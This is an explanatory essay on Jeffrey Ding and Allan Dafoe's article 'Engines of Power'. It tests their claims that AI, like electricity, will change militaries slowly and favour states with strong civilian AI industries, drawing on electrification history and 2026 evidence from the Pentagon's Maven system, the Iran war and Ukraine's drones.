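# Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's "Engines of Power": AI, electricity and the pace of change in military and economic power

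## What the article argues and whom it argues against

"Engines of Power" is an article by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe about how very broad technologies change military power. They argue from the history of electricity that artificial intelligence (AI) will change armed forces through a great many applications, that the change will take decades, and that it will favour militaries able to draw on a strong civilian AI industry. The comparison between AI and electricity was already common when they wrote, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng had popularised it in a 2017 speech at Stanford. They complained that scholars of war repeated the comparison but still analysed AI as if it were a single weapon, like the atomic bomb or the aircraft carrier.

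The article first appeared as a preprint, Ding and Dafoe (2021), *Engines of Power*. Ding was then a doctoral candidate at Oxford with a fellowship at Stanford. Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford and directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group where Ding also worked. The *European Journal of International Security* published the revised version, Ding and Dafoe (2023), *Engines of power*, in February 2023. By then, Ding was an assistant professor at George Washington University, and Dafoe was head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

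### What makes a technology general-purpose

The theory starts from the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, a term economists use for the few inventions, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, that they credit with long waves of growth. Such a technology meets three criteria. It has great scope for continual improvement. It is pervasive, meaning that it has many different uses and many industries use it. A screw doesn't meet this criterion because, although almost every industry uses screws, they only fasten things together. Finally, a general-purpose technology has strong complementarities with other technologies, so its full benefits come only after people have made complementary innovations, which can be further inventions, new skills or new ways of organising work around it.

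Ding and Dafoe illustrate the point about complementarities with the electrification of factories. Older factories ran on one central steam engine, which powered every machine through a system of shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy because the shafts and belts remained. The main gains in productivity came only when owners abandoned the shafts and gave each machine its own motor, which depended on better machine tools and better electrical storage. Owners could then standardise the flow of work and expand their plants, and mass production followed.

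Plenty of important military technologies fall short of the three criteria. Aircraft engines keep improving, and they combine well with other technologies, but they have a limited range of uses. Ding and Dafoe offer a rough test from ordinary language: people speak of the electrification or the computerisation of an army, and they have no such word for aircraft engines. Nuclear fission fails on the same criterion. It gave armed forces the bomb, and although the bomb's effects on strategy were large and hard to predict, the surprises came from how states behaved once they had it and not from a growing list of other uses. (Navies also run submarines and carriers on reactors, which the two authors leave out, but that is still a short list.)

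In the preprint, Ding and Dafoe concede that technologies fall along a spectrum, with no sharp line between general-purpose technologies and others, and that the economist Vernon Ruttan had counted aircraft as general-purpose. They counter with a survey of scholars' lists of general-purpose technologies, none of which included aircraft. Where the line falls matters because the rest of the theory applies only to general-purpose technologies.

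### From factories to armed forces

Ding and Dafoe apply the economics to war by treating the branches and divisions of a military as economists treat industries. They replace productivity with military effectiveness, which is how well armed forces turn resources into fighting power rather than how many resources they have. Their term for the change that a general-purpose technology brings about in this way is "general-purpose military transformation".

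The technology raises military effectiveness through two pathways. One is direct, through many separate military applications. Computers, for example, process data to help choose targets, manage supplies and break codes, and no single use accounts for their effect on armed forces. Early observers have little chance of telling which applications will matter, because there are so many and most depend on complementary innovations that nobody has made yet.

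The other pathway, called productivity spillover, runs through the civilian economy. A general-purpose technology makes the whole economy more productive, so it can supply more and better weapons. For the link between productivity and success in war, Ding and Dafoe rely on the political scientist Michael Beckley, who analysed hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies tended to have more effective militaries. His finding makes the spillover plausible but does not isolate what any one technology contributed.

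Both pathways are slow, for much the same reason that factories were slow. Armed forces have to train specialists and reorganise before they benefit much from a technology of this kind. Ding and Dafoe say that with electricity the delay lasted decades.

Ding and Dafoe argue that a military that wants to use a technology like electricity or computing in all its branches needs access to an industrial base in that technology, meaning civilian firms, skilled workers and infrastructure. Civilian life has far more uses for such a technology than war does, so civilian firms do most of the work of improving it and employ most of the people who understand it. Scholars of military innovation usually point to money, culture or tactical need to explain why one army adopts an invention and another does not. Ding and Dafoe accept that these factors matter for any particular innovation, but argue that the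 industrial base affects every innovation the technology makes possible. Nuclear weapons are different, because a state can keep a strong arsenal without being strong across the whole civilian nuclear industry.

This claim is more specific than the familiar one that rich countries fight better. Ding and Dafoe hold that even among developed states, it matters whether the civilian economy is strong in the particular technology. They test this by comparing how Britain and Russia electrified their forces before and during the First World War.

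The analogy between an army and an economy has weak points, and Ding and Dafoe admit two of them. Military effectiveness is much harder to measure than economic output. Also, the units of an army share a nominal mission and draw on one main budget, whereas firms compete in a market. This second difference could slow adoption or speed it up. An army at peace may adopt a technology more slowly than a firm would, because no competitor threatens to put it out of business. It may adopt one much faster during a war, or when orders from the top come with funding.

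### The forecasts they disputed

Between 2017 and 2019, several scholars published quite different views on how soon AI would change warfare or who would benefit.

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, wrote that the progress AI was poised to make over the next 10 to 20 years should lead the US Department of Defense to rethink its spending priorities on aircraft and ships. Their argument is good even if the timing is doubtful, because warships and fighter aircraft stay in service for decades, and a planner who waits for the change will already have bought ships and aircraft unsuited to it.

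Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to have significant effects on existing military activities in the "short to medium term". Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, based this forecast on what AI could already do. It was guiding weapons and finding patterns in intelligence data, and a program had outperformed an experienced military pilot in simulated air combat. The forecast did not depend on machines thinking as well as people do. Payne also argued that a small edge in the speed and accuracy of decisions could turn into dominance on the battlefield. This is probably the most serious challenge to the idea of a long delay, because if he is right, a few good applications may be enough and a military does not have to wait for hundreds to mature.

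The last author Ding and Dafoe place in this group is Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he wrote that narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, was the kind most likely to affect militaries over the next two decades. Ding and Dafoe read the three works as converging on ten to twenty years for a substantial transformation of military power, but the works agree less closely than that. Payne gave no number of years, and Horowitz was explaining why narrow AI deserved study ahead of more general systems. He also wrote repeatedly that it was too early to tell what the effects would be. Still, all three thought the matter pressing enough for governments to act on, and Ding and Dafoe do address that view. They think such forecasts confuse the rapid progress that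 is normal for a general-purpose technology with rapid adoption across armed forces, which is unusual.

The other dispute is about levelling, the narrowing of gaps between strong and weak militaries as a technology spreads. Horowitz made the fullest case for it, and started from the same premise as Ding and Dafoe, that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile, a submarine or a tank. Horowitz argued that technologies with commercial uses spread faster than purely military ones because companies everywhere have a motive to copy and sell them. Nineteenth-century railways gave armies a new way to mass troops, but dense rail networks were being built around the world for commerce, so no country could keep the advantage for long. Stealth technology, which has only military uses, has proved very hard to copy.

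Horowitz thought AI was likely to follow the pattern of the railways. Training an algorithm takes a lot of hardware, but the finished algorithm is software and takes far less computing power to run. Google had opened its machine-learning software TensorFlow to the public in 2015, and many researchers were publishing their findings openly. Horowitz concluded that if the algorithms militaries wanted closely resembled civilian ones, AI could narrow the gap between the United States and China, and between other states too.

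Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international relations at Tufts University, came to a similar view by comparing types of technology. In *Technological change and international relations*, Drezner (2019) stressed the nature of a technology and the public sector's role in driving it. Space programmes and other "prestige" technologies have high fixed costs, and governments dominate them. General-purpose technologies have lower fixed costs and private firms take the lead, so laggards can catch up more easily. Ding and Dafoe quote Drezner's claim that general-purpose technology has "a greater leveling effect than prestige tech". Taken literally, this is a modest claim, because a technology could have a greater levelling effect than prestige technology and still leave the leaders far ahead.

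Horowitz left open whether AI would narrow the gap between stronger and weaker states. If computing power became so expensive that only the wealthiest companies and countries could afford it, advanced AI would "help the rich get richer", and poorer states would fall further behind. The competition would also stay among the leading powers if the most valuable military uses, perhaps including algorithms that coordinate a battle, had no civilian counterpart. Even a borrowed civilian system would need extra protection against hacking and deception. Payne disagreed with Ding and Dafoe about the pace of change but agreed that the gains would be uneven, and thought that technical barriers and scarce expertise would favour advanced industrial societies such as the United States, Europe and perhaps China.

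Ding and Dafoe agree with Horowitz and Drezner, who make the case for levelling, that private firms lead in AI. Horowitz and Drezner think this makes the technology easier for others to get, while Ding and Dafoe think it makes the technology harder to use well without a strong industry at home. The two sides differ because they disagree about what counts as adoption. Ding and Dafoe argue that a military that buys one electric dynamo has not adopted electricity in any sense that matters for its power.

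In his 2018 article, Horowitz distinguishes between having a technology and using it well. He points out that every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. Prussia's advantage was organisational, however, and other armies then reorganised to match it. Ding and Dafoe think the main obstacle to using a new technology well lies in the civilian economy, where military leaders can do much less about it.

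### From preprint to publication

The preprint called its claim about who gains the "industrial dependency hypothesis", which held that a general-purpose technology "differentially advantages militaries that can draw from a robust industrial base" in that technology. By 2023 Ding and Dafoe had dropped the name but kept the claim. They had also added that a general-purpose military transformation can reinforce existing balances of power if the leading militaries have stronger links to the industrial base than their challengers. They thank an anonymous reviewer for help with this point.

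The condition makes the article's claim narrower than it may first appear. The strongest military may not have the best links to civilian industry, and if a challenger has them, the same reasoning favours the challenger. The published version therefore argues against the belief that gaps will close automatically, but it does not predict that the United States, or anyone else, will stay ahead. The condition also makes the argument harder to test than the bare hypothesis, since one has to know both how strong a country's AI industry is and how much of that strength its armed forces can use.

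### The claims about AI

Ding and Dafoe present AI as plausibly a general-purpose technology on the scale of electricity, but they are careful about how much they conclude from one historical case. Some AI systems act autonomously, unlike dynamos, and military competition today may differ in important ways from that of the late nineteenth century.

With those reservations, Ding and Dafoe hold that AI will matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in the autonomous weapons that attract most attention. AI could also improve military readiness by making manufacturing more efficient and adaptable. The largest military effects will come later than the forecasts of 2017 and 2018 suggested, perhaps not until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable. Nobody can yet foresee what the most important military uses will be. Militaries will find some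 applications much easier to adopt than others, just as searchlights and wireless telegraphy made different demands on the forces that adopted them. A broad pool of AI engineers will help a military more than star researchers or the most advanced systems. If the leading militaries have closer ties to civilian AI than their challengers do, AI could reinforce the existing balance of power.

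## Where AI changes warfare, and how soon

The case for a broad and slow transformation comes mainly from one historical example, the spread of electricity through armed forces between the mid-nineteenth century and the First World War. Ding and Dafoe reconstruct it from engineers' trade journals, officers' writings and the work of later historians. They compare what people expected electricity to do in war with what it did, and ask how long the change took.

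### Death rays and searchlights

Many people expected electricity to produce new weapons. In 1889 the *Electrical Review* looked forward to engines that would give enemy troops electric shocks "of infinite variety". Two years later the inventor of the Gatling gun claimed that a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world. Another publication predicted in 1896 that electric rays would revolutionise war, and in 1911 the magazine *Technical World* described the wars of 1950, when invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning and guns would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow. The idea survived into the 1930s, when, according to Ding and Dafoe's preprint, the British Air Ministry was worried by rumours of a German "death ray" and asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into it. He thought a ray unlikely and preferred to work on detecting aircraft by radio,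 which became radar.

Nobody ever built the rays. Searchlights guarded harbours and forts against night attacks, and telephones and wireless sets carried orders. In 1904 Russian operators jammed the radios of Japanese battleships. During the First World War Britain tracked German submarines through their radio traffic, and its codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, which helped bring the United States into the war. Electricity also changed how navies used the guns they already had. Each heavy gun on older battleships operated independently. Electric range finders and communications let the dreadnoughts, the new battleships of the 1900s, direct all their heavy guns from one central position and shoot accurately at much longer range.

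Electricity also increased military power through civilian industry. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent by 1919, and they made mass production possible. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were producing 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity with much of this increase, but wartime orders would have raised output anyway, and they acknowledge in a footnote that some economists doubt how much electrification improved productivity.

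This is good evidence that electricity's military effects were broad. The evidence that nobody could foresee them is weaker, because bad predictions show only that some people guessed badly. Ding and Dafoe write that twenty years after the dynamo appeared, which they date to 1866, even the most astute observers could not envision how it would transform military affairs. But in 1886 Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, wrote that every warship and fort would probably soon have a complete electrical system, with dynamos feeding lights and motors of all kinds. In 1904, the year of the Russian jamming, he also wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". A well-informed person could apparently foresee the general direction and still miss one of the most important applications.

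### How long electricity took

Ding and Dafoe measure the delay by tracing two innovations, radio and the electric firing of guns. They follow each through one service that adopted it early and one that adopted it late.

| Innovation and service | Enabling invention | First military equipment | First use in war | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, navies | Hertz demonstrates radio waves, 1888 | British fleet, 1900 | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | Royal Navy has a "patchy global network", 1914 |
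| Radio, air forces | Hertz, 1888 | Aircraft, 1916–18 | First World War, very ineffective | German air force, 1938 |
| Electric gun firing, navies | Alternating-current motor, 1886 | Royal Navy, early 1870s | First World War | Half the British battle fleet, 1914 |
| Electric gun firing, armies | Alternating-current motor, 1886 | General Electric miniguns, 1950s | Vietnam War, 1960s | United States buys 10,000 miniguns, 1960s |

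The published article labels the third of these rows "Air Force (late)", although every entry in it concerns the British navy. The preprint has the right label, so this is probably a production error. A more serious problem, in both versions, is that the Royal Navy was firing guns electrically more than a decade before the invention of the motor that supposedly made this possible. The row also changes subject halfway, because the entry for 1914 counts ships with centrally directed guns, a much more demanding system than an electric trigger. The minigun, a machine gun with barrels turned by an electric motor, is a third device. These two rows give very little evidence of how long anything took.

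Radio is the better case, though the fifty years for air forces somewhat overstate the delay, because Hertz demonstrated radio waves fifteen years before the first powered aeroplane flew. The German air force was fully equipped with radio by 1938, about twenty years after the first airborne sets. Naval radio, which took 26 years to go from the laboratory to wide use, is therefore the one clear example of the delay.

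Even in this example, the length of the delay depends on the starting date. Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with the submarine, which they do not count as a general-purpose technology and say had its effect after a relatively short delay. They date the submarine from 1900, when the US Navy introduced the first modern boat, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. But the British fleet also received its first wireless sets in 1900, and had its network by 1914. From first equipment to wide adoption, the submarine took 13 years and naval radio 14. The contrast appears only if one counts radio from Hertz's laboratory work and the submarine from a finished vessel.

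Militaries adopted some uses of electricity quickly. The French used searchlights during the siege of Paris in the Franco-Prussian War, and Ding and Dafoe say in the preprint that other countries soon adopted them. Their better evidence for a long transformation is how slowly the military uses of electricity accumulated. Britain created a corps to maintain its army's electrical and mechanical equipment only in 1942, and by May 1945 the corps had 158,000 officers and men. By 1960 electrical installations made up 30 per cent of the cost of a British warship.

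Ding and Dafoe also give a convincing organisational explanation for the delay. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899, and the equipment worked well enough, but full integration took about 15 years because senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority on board. Captains had less independence once headquarters could reach them by wireless.

### The 2050s forecast

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to breakthroughs in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, in the early 2010s. If AI follows the same timeline as electricity, they write, the period of gestation "could extend until around the 2050s". They concede in a footnote that there is some evidence that the delay before a general-purpose technology raises productivity has shortened over time. AI might also speed its own adoption, which electricity could not do.

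Estimates of when AI will change warfare depend heavily on which of electricity's delays one uses. If we count from 2012, when a deep neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, the 15 years the US Navy took to go from usable radio to full use would put the change in 2027. The 26 years naval radio took to go from the first science to wide adoption would put it in 2038. Only the 40 years the American economy took to electrify, from the 1880s to the 1920s, would put it in the 2050s.

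Ding and Dafoe summarise the rival forecast as a substantial transformation in ten to twenty years, which means 2027 to 2037 if counted from 2017, when Allen and Chan published their report. The shorter naval delay would put the change in 2027, the first year of that period, and the longer one would put it in 2038, a year after the period ends. It is odd to base a forecast about armed forces on the economic record when the military record in the same article points to an earlier date.

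A reasonable defence is that radio was a single application, while a general-purpose military transformation requires many, which should take longer to add up than any one of them. Ding and Dafoe say that electricity had spread across a wide range of military uses only by the Second World War, some sixty years after the 1880s. The same interval would take AI into the 2070s. The 15-year figure also favours the rivals, because it counts from when the navy could already use radio at sea. Counting from AI's first known use in war, at the end of 2017, moves the date from 2027 to 2032. That is still well inside the rivals' window, but it is a date for only one application.

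Nobody can say in December 2026 that the rivals were wrong, because the window doesn't open until 2027. It is possible to say how far adoption has gone, as long as a system's first use, its wide adoption and its effect on fighting power are treated separately.

### From first use to wide adoption

The most directly relevant system is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) draws on reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson to date its first use to December of that year, in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. AI thus took about five years to go from a laboratory breakthrough to use in a war zone, compared with sixteen for radio.

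Maven has since grown into a platform, built by the data company Palantir, that commanders and their staffs use to combine intelligence and choose targets. Its wide adoption is very recent. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a formal programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the Marine Corps extended it to all its commands in October.

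General-purpose chatbots spread even faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models such as Gemini and ChatGPT. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes a senior official who said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, and 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had now used the portal. Within days, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but by either count most of the workforce had tried the portal within ten months of its opening.

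This is much faster than one would expect from electricity, and it counts against the claim that rapid adoption across military applications is uncharacteristic of such technologies. How much it counts depends on what the users are doing. About half a million of them, or one in six of the department's personnel, seem to use generative AI nearly every day, and the portal is mainly for back-office work. By the standard Ding and Dafoe apply to a single dynamo, a login is weak evidence that an office has reorganised its work.

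### The effect on fighting power

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has been Maven's largest test so far. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. According to an intelligence official cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, image recognition had raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

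That is at least a fiftyfold gain in one task. But 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, far below even the lower of the two AI-assisted figures. Something other than processing speed must have set the limit over the whole campaign, perhaps aircraft, munitions or the supply of worthwhile targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that by July the American commander in the region was telling Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted".

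The war has not ended in victory. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at Carnegie, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with success. Steckler concludes that faster targeting has not brought strategic success or changed the nature of American warfare, and compares counting targets to counting the bombs dropped on Vietnam.

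AI may still have made American forces more effective, since an air force can become much better at bombing and still lose a war that bombing cannot win. Measuring what Maven added would require comparing the campaign with a similar one fought without it, and nobody has published such a comparison. Any assessment should also count errors. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 civilians by O'Connor's count and more than 175 people by Steckler's. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. For the earlier campaigns, Shabibi found no evidence from Somalia that Maven had reduced harm to civilians. The share of strikes Maven assisted remains secret, so outsiders cannot isolate its effect, good or bad.

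The older literature on revolutions in military affairs sets a stricter test. In an early assessment of AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used that term only for changes in which armed forces adopt new ways of operating and new organisations to suit a technology. It judged that AI had produced neither change in the United States or China. The Iran campaign was faster than earlier American air campaigns but recognisably of the same kind.

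### Intelligence, logistics and weapons

Ding and Dafoe's prediction about where AI would matter has proved more accurate than their prediction about timing. They expected larger effects in communications, decision support, intelligence and logistics than in weapons. By 2026, the most important American use was Maven, a system for sorting intelligence and supporting decisions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, said at a mid-2026 Council on Foreign Relations panel, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, that Maven was drawing on 170 sources of information. He said it was fair to ask how much of this was AI and how much was simply linking databases together.

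Maven also resembles the central gun control of the dreadnoughts. The aircraft and missiles were mostly of familiar kinds, but the system that directed them was new. Like gun control, Maven falls somewhere between decision support and weaponry, so its success does not clearly belong to either category in the prediction.

Logistics is further behind. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems. Yet Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not good at connecting its supply chains, according to Harper. He worried about whether those supply chains could sustain a war lasting months or years.

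The best evidence on the other side comes from Ukraine. Steckler cites a 2025 finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and one Ukrainian firm sells a guidance module for $300 per drone. If those figures are right, AI inside a cheap weapon has produced a clearer battlefield gain than anything published about Maven. This is still far from autonomous warfare. Every drone needs at least one human pilot, Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025, and the strikes remain imprecise. One speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations panel knew of no true AI-controlled swarm anywhere.

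The claim that nobody could foresee AI's main uses looks weaker so far. Payne's 2018 list already included finding patterns in intelligence data, and the Pentagon had started Project Maven the year before. The role of a general language model was harder to predict, and the applications may look very different in twenty years.

### Why adoption is slow

Steckler gives the most detailed account of the barriers to military adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as his main example. He names eight: unsolved technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, weak manufacturing, testing, the difficulty of fitting new systems into existing units, and the time that human oversight takes. Steckler is a former army aviation officer, and he interviewed officials, soldiers and manufacturers for the study. He works at GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe founded, and draws on Ding's later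 work. His study is therefore not an independent test of their theory, but most of its evidence is new.

Several of the cases resemble that of naval radio. In Iraq in 2006, an army brigade paired Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander said the pairing raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The army treated drones as assistants to helicopter pilots instead of rethinking how the two might fight together. From 2014 until 2025 it paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing drone that could not launch as quickly as the Apache or fly in the same weather. Another programme, Replicator, was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years of its start in 2023, but it delivered hundreds. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat.

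Drones are hard to field quickly because someone has to manufacture them, train people to fly them and keep them supplied. Steckler accepts that software alone is easier to build and spread, which helps to explain why Maven and GenAI.mil moved much faster than Replicator. But software also depends on physical infrastructure. The Pentagon cannot train models on secret data in commercial data centres, and James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, told a conference in September that computing power was among its biggest challenges, as Harper reports.

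War removes some of these barriers. Ukraine has cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Steckler expects that in an all-out war with a power such as China, political and bureaucratic resistance in the United States would collapse first, followed by resistance from military culture. The US Navy became a true radio navy only under the pressure of the First World War, and Maven's users doubled in the months after the bombing of Iran began. A timetable counted in years from 2012 leaves out the effect of war, and a large war could bring the date forward considerably. It would do less to speed up manufacturing, since American drone makers still depend on China for batteries, rare earths and simpler chips.

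## Whether AI widens or narrows gaps between militaries

Even slow adoption can change the balance of power if one side adopts faster than the other. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to favour militaries with good access to a strong civilian AI industry, whereas Horowitz and Drezner thought a technology led by private firms would help weaker militaries catch up. Ding and Dafoe's historical evidence comes mostly from the US Army's dealings with the electrical industry and a comparison of Britain with Russia.

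### Why civilian industry should matter

Until 1898 the US Army preferred direct current for all its electrical projects, although civilian industry was already moving to alternating current. The army's coastal forts therefore needed separate power systems, and costs rose until the army accepted the civilian standard. Ding and Dafoe take this as a clear sign that an army cannot electrify widely using a different standard from civilian industry.

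The army also had to compete with industry for skilled people, and it had trouble keeping its electricians. Shortly before the war, it paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while civilian employers paid about $100 for similar skills.

However, the pay figures also show that the industry that produced the country's electricians outbid the army for them. A strong industrial base helps a military only if the military can hire, conscript or persuade the people who work in it.

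Ding and Dafoe's evidence for Britain comes from the files of more than 8,000 men who appealed against conscription in Middlesex between 1916 and 1918. Of the men who argued that their civilian work served the national interest, far more were electrical workers than workers in chemicals, steel or submarines. This may show how much the war effort needed civilian electricians, but Middlesex may also just have had a lot of them.

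### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Russia was a great power in 1914, but its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. It had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When World War I cut off those imports, Russian factories could not replace them.

The weakness showed at Tannenberg in August 1914. One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The Germans won the battle and took about 100,000 prisoners. One comparison of military signals at the start of the war puts Britain and Russia at opposite extremes.

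Russian commanders sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms, and they did very well with electric mines. These mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian Mine School. But the mine specialists were one of the country's few groups of electrical specialists, and their skill did not spread to the rest of the armed forces.

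Ding and Dafoe use the submarine to argue that the electrical gap between Russia and Britain wasn't simply a result of Russia being poorer or having a conservative military culture. The submarine appeared in the same period but is not a general-purpose technology. If either explanation were right, Russia should have done just as badly with submarines. But it had 18 of them before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, and British submarines there sank 15 in all.

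The comparison is ingenious, but it doesn't rule out poverty as an explanation. Britain had sent only a small flotilla to the Baltic, so the tally doesn't compare the two countries' whole submarine forces. A submarine force is also small, so a poor country can concentrate its best engineers and sailors in a few dozen boats. It cannot do the same for the communications of an army of millions, whatever kind of technology is involved.

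Submarines also ran on electric motors under water. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote that one of the main shortcomings of the Russian boats came from dependence on Germany for diesel-electric engines. They reasonably count this as further evidence of Russia's electrical weakness, but it also means that submarines were partly an electrical technology, so they make a poor control.

A better test would compare countries of similar wealth. Germany and the United States were ahead of Britain in civilian electrification, and several of Britain's largest electrical manufacturers were subsidiaries of German or American firms. If the theory is right, German and American forces should have been ahead of Britain's too. Ding and Dafoe do not make this comparison, and the known evidence does not favour their theory. The US Navy took until about 1914 to integrate radio, and by then the Royal Navy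 already had its global network. Germany exploited intercepted Russian signals at Tannenberg, but within two weeks, at the Marne, German headquarters largely lost touch with the armies on its right wing.

Britain was arguably strong in the branches that mattered, since it owned most of the world's undersea telegraph cables and was home to Marconi's wireless company. But if strength in one or two branches was enough, that counts against the theory, which is about breadth across the whole industry. The history seems to support the weaker claim that a country with almost no electrical industry could not electrify its forces, but that among countries that had one, its size did not decide who used electricity best in war.

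### What Iran's drones show

The case that AI narrows gaps between militaries now rests heavily on the Iran war. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) that drones and AI are bringing adversaries of the United States closer to it in military power. In the 39 days of fighting before the ceasefire of 8 April, Iran launched more than 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and its government survived. In *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (2026), Feldstein gives the same figure for drones but counts only 1,300 missiles. He also reports that the attacks hit at least 228 military structures or pieces of equipment, including a $300 million radar in Jordan.

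Very little of this seems to have depended on AI. Most of the drones were Shaheds, which cost $20,000 to $50,000 each. A Shahed typically fixes its position by satellite around take-off and then navigates with gyroscopes (Bekhtaoui, 2026, *Why Iranian drones are hard to stop*). The more than 100 drones that Iran sent towards Israel in June 2025 followed routes loaded before launch and could not change course, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. Iran's drones became more accurate during the 2026 war, but The National (2026) credits navigation chips and antennas that resist jamming, and Feldstein thinks Russian help with targeting was the likely cause.

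In CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, Kateryna Bondar reviews the drone types used in the first week, some identified from wreckage, and mentions onboard AI only as something defenders should acquire. Farzin Nadimi, in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 2)*, lists AI and swarming among the things Iran will probably want when it rebuilds. The published evidence gives no reason to credit AI with the campaign's success, though Iranian planners may have used it in ways that outsiders cannot see.

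Price and geography explain much more. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so the defenders could shoot down most of the drones and still lose money on each one. Nadimi reports in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)* that they shot down about 90 per cent. Russia launched more than 10,000 similar drones at Ukraine in nearly the same period, and a similar share were intercepted, but the attacks had less effect. Iran's targets were only 100 to 300 kilometres away and included refineries, gas plants and one of the world's busiest shipping lanes.

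Drones narrowed the gap in one respect by letting Iran make the war very expensive for its enemies, but Iran could not protect itself. Feldstein puts the damage to Iran's economy at $270 billion, or 57 per cent of its annual output, and most of its senior leaders died. Maven, the important AI in the campaign, belonged to the stronger side.

The war in Ukraine is better evidence that AI itself can help a weaker force. AI guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets and reduces the training pilots need. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told the podcaster Jordan Schneider that after about half an hour of instruction, a pilot with AI guidance hits the target more often than an elite pilot without it. If he is right, AI can replace a skill that takes a long time to teach, which most helps an army short of trained people.

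Russia has done something similar without much of an AI industry. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, reports that Russia's Lancet attack drone uses smuggled Nvidia computing modules to identify targets. Ding and Dafoe could fairly compare the Lancet to the Russian mines of the 1850s, a good application that depended on a small group of experts. But if every success by a weaker state counts as an isolated application, nothing could count against the theory. A counterexample would be a country with a weak technology sector whose forces used AI well in many functions at once. Ukraine comes closest, but Ruzic describes small firms and volunteer engineers working directly with its soldiers, which is roughly the kind of industrial base Ding and Dafoe have in mind.

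The United States has struggled to make cheap drones because it lacks the civilian industry for them. Small military drones grew out of the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. By Scharre's figures, Ukraine produces four million drones a year and the US Army is buying 50,000. But American forces used a cheap attack drone, LUCAS, in the first strikes on Iran. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that it took only 18 months to pass through the Pentagon's buying process. Using an Iranian design helped shorten that process.

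This supports Ding and Dafoe's view that civilian industry limits what a military can do. It also creates a difficulty for their argument, because the small attack drone, like the submarine, is not a general-purpose technology. If the industrial base matters this much for drones, its importance is not limited to technologies like electricity and AI.

### Free models and scarce computing power

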